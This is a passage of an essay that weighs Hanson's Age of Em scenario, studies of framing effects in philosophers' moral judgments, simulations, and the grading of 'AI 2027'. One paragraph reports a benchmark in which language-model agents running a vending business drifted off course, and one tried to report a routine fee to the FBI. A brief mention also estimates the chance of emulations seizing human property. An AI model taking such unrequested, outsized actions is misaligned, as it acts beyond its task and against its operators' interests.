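If every emulation had one vote, a rich group could win elections by running many cheap, slow copies. Hanson thinks that weighting votes by speed might work, but fast bosses would then count for more than their workers, and the retired ghosts for almost nothing. A philosopher could turn any of these problems into a short thought experiment only after noticing it.

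### Caplan on who counts

Caplan mainly complains that Hanson claims to avoid the philosophy of mind but writes as if emulations were as human as anyone else. He says a truly neutral author would have given biological humans half the book. In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* (Bet On It), he estimates that they got about 2 percent. Hanson replied that very little happens to biological humans in the year or two he describes, and that avoiding words like "people" throughout would have made the book unreadable.

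This is a fair defence of how the book is written. But if Caplan is right to doubt that emulations would be conscious, and welfare requires consciousness, then nearly all the welfare in this world belongs to the humans Hanson mostly leaves out. They could no longer earn wages, though their investments would very quickly make them rich as a group. Hanson admits on his blog that whether the poorest humans starve would depend mostly on how well humans insured one another and shared what they had.

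Hanson expects emulations to leave human property alone, much as working people today don't rob the retired, because both groups rely on the same laws. Caplan points out that this restraint would have to last for a very long time as emulations experience it. If each generation has a 0.5 percent chance of seizing everything and a hundred generations pass in a calendar year, the chance of a seizure that year is about 40 percent. Hanson answers that he offered only "a reasonable hope". After a later debate, he wrote in a comment at Econlib that he had meant to put the chance of emulations exterminating humanity within a year at 30 percent at most.

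Caplan also thinks employers would copy the most robot-like people they could find and treat them as slaves. In Bet On It's *Robin's Turing Test*, he argues that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners don't have to spend money on terrorising them. Hanson replies that today's most productive people aren't docile or robot-like. Fear of pain can drive routine physical work, he says, but it does little for jobs that need initiative or careful thought. He adds that subsistence wages remove most of the profit from owning slaves, because a worker who earns only what it costs to run her leaves nothing for an owner to take. But owners can be cruel without making a profit, so emulations would still need legal protection.

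Caplan first estimated that at least 90 percent of Hanson's details would be wrong if he was right about docility. After checking claims from five random pages, he lowered this to 80 percent. In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson set aside four of the 23 quotations as misreadings or claims that Caplan hadn't really assessed. Caplan disagreed with 12 of the remaining 19, or 63 percent, and six of those disagreements came from his view that emulations would be robot-like. Five pages are a small sample, and both men were judging their own dispute. Still, the exercise shows that much of the scenario depends on which people employers would choose to copy.

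### Whether competition would leave anything human

Alexander accepts most of Hanson's reasoning but worries about where it leads. He imagines a company that replaces its workers with robots and its chief executive with an algorithm. Its owners become automated banks and its customers other automated companies, until the whole economy grows without benefiting anyone. He calls this the Ascended Economy, an idea he takes from the writer Nick Land, and he thinks the age of emulations would be an early stage of it. Employers could suppress emulated workers' sexual desire, keep them permanently on the equivalent of a stimulant, and control the reward centres of their brains. Eventually the workers might be unable to think about anything except their task.

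In *Alexander on Age of Em*, published on Overcoming Bias, Hanson answers that many of the traits Alexander wants to protect make people better at their jobs. Breaks improve performance even in motivated workers, a wandering mind notices hidden problems, and love can help people form and keep relationships. He adds that Alexander has a demanding job as a psychiatrist and writes long essays in his spare time, so Alexander is the sort of person employers would copy. Hanson sees no reason to deny that such a person's working hours have value.

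He is right that hard work doesn't make a life inhuman, but his wage argument makes the longer-term worry more serious. A commenter on his reply points out that if wages barely cover running costs, a modified mind that does the same work with 10 percent less processing power can undercut an unmodified one. Daydreaming would then last only if it added at least as much to a mind's earnings as it costs to run.

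Hanson's answer therefore depends on engineers being unable to make more than small changes to minds. Alexander thinks this limit would weaken quickly, because researchers could test each change on thousands of copies and restore any that went wrong. Hanson doesn't claim the limit would last into the distant future, and says it is reasonable to worry about what might be lost.

### A year or two of history

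Hanson's scenario covers only a year or two of calendar time. Emulations typically run at 1,000 times human speed, so two calendar years would be 2,000 subjective years for them, and a century-long career would take about five weeks. We can learn something from the scenario about how digital lives might begin, but not what the millionth year would be like. In *Finale*, Hanson says that some early readers were disappointed that he covered only the next era. He thinks understanding it is a good first step towards understanding later ones, which seems reasonable. But rules and habits that last for two years may not last much longer.

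Hanson assumed that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrived. AI has since advanced much faster than brain emulation, so that now looks unlikely, and the era may never happen as he describes it. His wage argument could still apply to AI systems, since it requires only workers that firms can copy cheaply. But much of what he says about retirement, friendship and losing flexibility assumes a human brain.

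Slow retirees would have the best chance of outliving the era, but they would experience very little of it. At a thousandth of human speed, two calendar years would feel like about 17 hours, and at a millionth, about a minute. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* notes that the slowest emulations would jump immediately into whatever comes next, even if the era somehow lasted a thousand years. If they then lived for a very long time, they would spend almost all of their lives in a world Hanson doesn't describe.

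## Are scenario models more reliable than thought experiments?

Hanson's detailed scenario raises questions that short thought experiments miss, but a method that raises good questions can still lead people to bad answers. We can't check moral judgments from either method against a future whose value we already know, so we have to compare the methods using indirect signs of reliability.

One sign of a reliable judgment is that it stays the same when the question is reworded without changing the facts, or asked after a different question. A reader who thinks it would be good for Mara to live another thousand years should still think so in either case. Tobia et al. apply a similar standard to philosophers, whose moral intuitions are better than other people's only if they are less likely to depend on factors irrelevant to their truth.

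Agreement between independent judges is also a good sign, but only if they don't share a mistake. If a thousand people all picture Mara as a frail 85-year-old, they may agree that she should stop, but their agreement is no stronger evidence than one person's judgment.

A reliable judge must also respond to what matters. Someone who calls every future dreadful is consistent and agrees with everyone else who does the same, but his verdicts don't distinguish good futures from bad ones. This responsiveness is hard to test because people disagree about what matters. A hedonist expects doubling the length of a happy life to double its value, while someone who accepts Bramble's view of repeated pleasures doesn't. A fair test has to either use a change that both sides care about, such as replacing Mara's pleasure with agony, or compare a person's verdicts with principles she already holds.

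Failing these tests is a good reason to doubt a judgment, but a judgment could pass them all and still be false, as many confident and widely shared moral judgments have been.

### Philosophers and the order of questions

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman found that the order in which professional philosophers read moral dilemmas changed their judgments about as much as it changed other people's. They then tried to remove the effect, but it persisted, as they report in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*. These results suggest that philosophers' training doesn't protect them from the errors ordinary people make about imagined cases, as philosophers often assume it does.

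The second study had 497 participants with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each read two cases in which a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In the Switch case, somebody diverts it onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person instead. In the other case, somebody stops it by putting a person in its path, either by pushing a hiker with a heavy backpack (Push) or by pulling a lever that drops someone onto the track (Drop). Half the participants read Push and half read Drop. They rated each action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

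Among those who read Push and Switch, 24 percent rated the two actions equally when Switch came first, compared with 45 percent when Push came first. People who have just condemned the pushing tend to judge the switch similarly. Professors who specialised in ethics did no better. Of these, 26 percent rated their two cases equally with Switch first and 56 percent with Switch second. The study included only 99 of these specialists, and this was one comparison among many, so the result doesn't show that specialists are worse than other philosophers.

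Wording had an even larger effect. In one problem, a disease will kill 800 people unless the government acts. One programme saves 200 for certain, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving everybody and otherwise saves nobody. Among philosophers, 79 percent chose the gamble when the options were described by how many people would die, but only 32 percent did when the same options were described by how many would be saved. The figures for non-philosophers were 83 and 43 percent.

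Schwitzgebel and Cushman made half the participants wait 15 seconds before answering and asked them to consider other ways of describing the case. These participants took roughly twice as long, but order and wording influenced them just as much. Philosophers who knew the cases, claimed expertise on them or said they had held a stable opinion beforehand showed no detectable difference in these effects. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), later research has confirmed the order effects in philosophers.

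David Mandel has suggested that the wording affects answers because people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200 will be saved", which would give them a good reason to prefer the safe programme. If so, the wording should have mattered just as much in the second problem each participant read, but answers to that problem were closer to an even split.

These experiments concerned boxcars and disasters, so they don't show how stable our judgments about very long lives are. But scenarios about such lives are easy to reword in the same way. Ten billion minds that each live happily for a century can also be described as ten billion minds that die at a hundred, and someone who reads the second description may be more inclined to prefer a million minds that live for a million years. A reader might also judge Mara's garden more harshly right after reading about Parfit's muzak and potatoes than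 right after reading about Elina's misery.

The order of the cases affected some intuitions much more than others. It changed the average rating of Switch by a full point, but that of Push only from 5.5 to 5.2. So the results support checking each intuition by varying the question, rather than rejecting them all. Relying on general principles instead might not avoid the problem. In the 2012 study, 62 or 46 percent of philosophers supported the principle that killing someone as a means is worse than killing them as a side effect, depending on which cases they had read first. The later study didn't find that effect.

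### What a short case can isolate

The same ratings show why philosophers like short cases. On average, participants gave Push 5.3, Drop 4.5 and Switch 3.7. In both Push and Drop, the victim's body stops the boxcar, and the main difference is whether the killer uses his hands or a lever. He uses a lever in both Drop and Switch, but he needs the victim's body to save the others only in Drop. About half of the gap between Push and Switch is therefore associated with touching the victim, and half with using his body. Real railway accidents differ in too many ways at once to separate these two factors.

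*The Computational Philosophy* (Mayo-Wilson and Zollman, 2020) lists this among six common uses of thought experiments. Arthur Danto, for example, imagined a gallery of identical red canvases, only some of which are art. Since they all look the same, their appearance can't be what makes some of them art.

A reader who dislikes the thought of Mara's million years could find out why by changing one detail at a time. She could compare two Maras who differ only in whether they remember their first century, then two who differ only in whether their friends survive. Hanson's world is much less useful for this. In it, a plumber's copy works for subsistence wages, comes from a tiny group of originals and disappears that evening, so a reader who recoils from all of it can't easily tell which part repels her.

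Some features of a society can't change without changing others. If nobody dies of old age, inheritance, promotion, marriage and politics will all change too. A thought experiment in which people never die and everything else stays the same describes a society that probably couldn't exist, and the reader's reaction to it may tell us little about one that could.

### Assumptions a computer won't fill in

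Mayo-Wilson and Zollman argue that simulations can be more effective than thought experiments for five of the six uses they discuss, including working out how a society would behave under different conditions. The exception is eliciting intuitions about right and wrong; they say, for example, that no simulation will show whether abortion is moral.

The argument starts from a view of why thought experiments succeed in physics. Galileo could imagine a ball rolling on a frictionless surface because he had watched many real balls, and balls obey the same laws everywhere. Societies have many more interacting parts, and their norms differ from place to place, so a person's experience of her own society is a poor guide to a very different one.

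An example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of a segregated city. He put two groups on a checkerboard and let people move if fewer than a third of their neighbours belonged to their own group. Everyone was content to live in a mixed area, yet on average about three-quarters of their neighbours ended up being from their own group. Most people wouldn't expect such mild preferences to divide a city so sharply.

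Mayo-Wilson and Zollman also admit to guessing wrong themselves. Their example involves humans trying to learn a language from aliens who want to deceive them. If the language has only two words, no meaningful communication develops, and they expected the same with three. But in a model by the philosopher Elliott Wagner, three words can lead to chaos. The aliens deceive the humans for a while, the humans catch on, and the situation keeps reversing at moments that nobody could predict without perfectly exact information. Since intuition can fail with just two groups and three words, it deserves very little trust when applied to a civilisation of a trillion minds.

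Writing a model also makes people notice what they have assumed. Kant argued that if everyone broke promises when it suited them, nobody would believe promises any more. A programmer modelling this has to decide who learns about a broken promise, how long they remember it, and whether they hold it against one person or everybody. Similarly, to model the suggestion that digital minds should be free to leave a bad life, a programmer has to specify who receives the request, how long they take to respond, and what happens if they earn money from the mind that wants to leave.

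But a simulation can produce a result that nobody understands. Di Paolo, Noble and Bullock (2000), in *Simulation models as opaque thought experiments*, propose treating simulations as thought experiments whose conclusions follow from their premises in a way that isn't obvious. A reader can see at once why the conclusion follows in the case of Danto's canvases, but a modeller has to change a simulation's assumptions one at a time and rerun it to find out which of them produced the result. Philosophers test short cases in the same way, by changing one detail at a time.

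Mayo-Wilson and Zollman concede that modellers sometimes choose an assumption because it is convenient to implement in their software, and then trust the result too much. They recommend using both simulations and thought experiments, since the two tend to go wrong in different ways.

### A life of 500 pursuits

Greene's suggestion that fading memory could keep a long life fresh is simple enough to model on paper. Suppose a mind enjoys 500 pursuits, each taking a year, and completely forgets a pursuit *M* years after last taking it up, so that it seems new again.

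If the mind goes through its pursuits in a fixed order and remembers only the last 200 years, each pursuit seems new whenever the mind returns to it, even when it takes up the piano for the 2,000th time. If it remembers the last 1,000 years, it recognises everything it does from year 501 onwards, so it notices the repetition in all but the first 500 years of a million-year life.

Both results depend on the fixed order, and few people live by a 500-year timetable. If the mind instead has a probability *p* of choosing a particular pursuit in any year, the chance that the pursuit seems new when the mind next chooses it is

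(1 − *p*)ᴹ

For a mind that chooses at random, *p* is 1/500 for every pursuit. A mind with favourites might spend half its years on 20 pursuits and divide the rest among the other 480. The table gives the long-run share of years that seem new.

| How the mind chooses | Memory of 200 years | Memory of 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | 100% | 0% |
| At random | 67% | 14% |
| Half its years on 20 favourites | 41% | 18% |

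With random choice, the mind with the shorter memory notices repetition in a third of its years, even though it forgets everything long before it could have tried all 500 pursuits. In the last row, having favourites makes life seem more repetitive for the mind that forgets quickly, as one would expect, but slightly less repetitive for the mind that remembers for a thousand years. This is because a mind busy with its favourites returns to everything else less often, and so has more time to forget it. This effect would be hard to see just by imagining the life, but finding it took only one extra row of arithmetic.

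The model is crude. Real memories fade unevenly, and someone who has forgotten her piano lessons may still be able to play. It also leaves out pursuits that the mind invents along the way. But a critic can identify any of these assumptions and change it, which is harder to do with Nagel's feeling that he would never get bored.

No calculation with the model can settle whether forgotten repetition is worth having. The mind with a fixed order and a 200-year memory lives for a million years. If a year has full value whenever it seems new, all of those years count. If repeated pleasures add nothing, as Bramble thinks, only the first 500 do, so the two answers differ by a factor of 2,000.

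Suppose Mara is about to take up the piano for the 2,000th time. She is excited, and believes she has never played. Is the coming year worth as much to her as the first one was? A reader can imagine this fairly well because it concerns a single year, and the two years differ in only one way. The model shows that this question matters much more than whether Mara will ever notice the repetition.

Researchers can also watch artificial agents over long runs, though these agents are not known to experience anything. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs had language models run a simulated vending-machine business. Ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee were all easy tasks, but each run could involve processing more than 20 million tokens (small pieces of text). The better models of the time usually made a profit. But every model had runs in which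 it went off course, for example by misreading a delivery date, and rarely recovered. One agent concluded that its business had closed and tried to report the continuing $2 daily fee to the FBI.

Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these breakdowns and when an agent's working memory filled up. This is useful for modelling long digital lives because it suggests that small errors can build up and ruin a long run even when forgetting isn't the cause. But the finding is very weak evidence about welfare, since the benchmark measured money, and an agent that writes frantic emails may only be imitating the human writing it learned from. The runs also covered months of simulated business rather than centuries, and much stronger models have since appeared.

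### Why detail convinces people

Every detail added to a scenario makes it less likely to come true, though a detailed scenario can seem more believable than a vague one. Suppose a story about digital minds has ten steps, each 80 percent likely given the steps before it. A reader could reasonably accept each step, but the chance that the whole story comes true is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. With ten more such steps, it is about 1 percent.

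The probability that two things both happen can never be higher than the probability that one of them does, but *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) showed how readily people judge it to be higher. In July 1982, at a congress on forecasting, Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 professional analysts in two groups. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then suspend relations. The first group's typical estimate was 0.14 percent and the second group's was 0.47 percent, even though the first group's estimate should have included the possibility of a suspension after an invasion. The invasion gave the analysts a reason for the break in relations, which made the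 break easier to believe.

*Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay about these experiments, describes one that doesn't depend on how people interpret "probable", which they may use loosely to mean something like "makes sense". Participants could win $25 if the sequence they chose came up in a series of die rolls. One option was the same as another but with an extra roll at the front, so it could never come up without the shorter one, yet most people bet on the longer sequence. Tversky and Kahneman found that people make the mistake much less often when they have to say how many cases out of a hundred fit each description.

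*Burdensome Details*, a companion essay, warns that this could let futurists win acceptance for large numbers of unsupported claims by attaching them to a few strong ones. Hanson partly guards against this by rarely resting one uncertain detail on another, but most readers will still remember his world as a whole.

Scenario exercises can mislead even people who use them to become more open-minded. Consultants sell them to businesses as a cure for overconfidence. Econlib (2006) recounts how the psychologist Philip Tetlock had political experts imagine many possible futures for Canada, including its break-up, and for the Japanese economy. Tetlock found that each future seemed more likely to the experts once they had imagined it in detail, so their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 100 percent. For example, an expert who gives Canada a 60 percent chance of holding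 together, and a 20 percent chance to each of four ways it could split, has assigned a total of 140 percent. The experts who were normally most open to other views were the most affected. The organisers of a later forecasting tournament taught scenario-building with a warning against this mistake.

The same thing could happen to people thinking about digital minds. If they spend an hour imagining how Mara's operators might restore her 365,000 times, they may come to believe this is much more likely, although they have learned nothing new about how operators behave. Spending an hour imagining a charming virtual village could mislead them in the other direction.

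### Using a scenario without believing it

An improbable scenario can still be useful, because whether a future would be good doesn't depend on how likely it is. Hanson's plumber is worth thinking about even if no such plumber ever exists, because the example shows that "Would you like to be copied?" leaves out which copy you would be.

Ed Finn, who directs the Center for Science and the Imagination at Arizona State University, defends science fiction on similar grounds in Issues in Science and Technology (2025). He calls its role "not predictive, but exploratory". A good story about cars also includes the traffic jams they cause. A writer who puts characters into an invented future has to decide who owns, pays for and maintains the new machine. Finn cites the legal scholar Ryan Calo, who wrote that a story by Paolo Bacigalupi had shown him an important connection in robotics law that he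 had never thought of.

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the 2025 scenario "AI 2027", says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague claims are more likely to be true. He still thinks working through specific hypotheses is valuable, even when they are unlikely.

This is a good defence of scenarios as a way to discover what matters. It is less helpful to someone who has to act, because she needs to know how likely each future is as well as how good or bad it would be. Comparing several very different scenarios to find what they have in common can reduce the problem. Suppose minds get trapped in bad lives in a world of competing companies, in one with a single owner, and in one run by a well-meaning government with slow officials. A secure right to leave would then be worth having even if each scenario is unlikely. Finn likewise advises imagining two or three futures instead of one.

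### What the grading of "AI 2027" could settle

"AI 2027" also shows how far a scenario can be checked against real events. It describes AI progress from 2025 through 2027 in unusual detail, with numbers, and the organisation behind it, AI Futures Project, later graded its own predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concludes that progress on the measurable predictions was about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario.

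Some of the scenario's predictions were close. It predicted that OpenAI's annualised revenue would reach $18 billion, and the actual figure was about $20 billion. Other predictions overestimated the speed of progress. The scenario had scores on a test of coding ability rising from 72 to 85 percent by the middle of 2025, but the best real score was 74.5 percent, so the actual rise was about a fifth of the predicted one.

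Even here, the overall score depends on the graders' choices. They averaged over categories of prediction because 7 of their 15 individual predictions were about computing power, and they didn't want one topic to dominate. If they had averaged over individual predictions, progress would have come out at 75 percent of the predicted pace, and the median would have been 84 percent. In a discussion at Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that the very low score for AI's help with software research came mostly from a change in their estimate of how much AI was helping to begin with, rather than from slow progress since then.

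The less numerical predictions were harder to grade. The graders judged most of them to be on pace, but they had written the predictions themselves and had to decide whether each had come true in spirit. Other claims can't be scored at all. A reader commenting on LessWrong's copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* pointed out that nobody can yet grade the statement that a model is "aligned", meaning roughly that it has the goals its developers intended.

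Still, these disputes are about how to measure facts, so better measurements could narrow them, whereas a disagreement about values could survive perfect measurement. Suppose that a society of emulations appears and Hanson has correctly predicted its wages, its speed and the thousand or so humans its members were copied from. Caplan could accept every figure and still be horrified by how little human extinction lowers Hanson's rating of a future. Accurate predictions about wages would give Caplan no reason to trust Hanson's judgment about extinction.

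Researchers can't check such ratings against the facts, but they could test whether the ratings are stable, as Schwitzgebel and Cushman did with philosophers. They could give two groups of readers accounts of Hanson's plumber that differ only in the main character. One group would follow the copy who carries on the next morning, and the other would follow one of the 99 who don't. Both groups would know about all 100 copies, so this difference shouldn't affect how good they think that world is. If it changed their ratings as much as the wording of the disease problem changed philosophers' answers, Hanson's economics would have done little to make their moral judgments more reliable.
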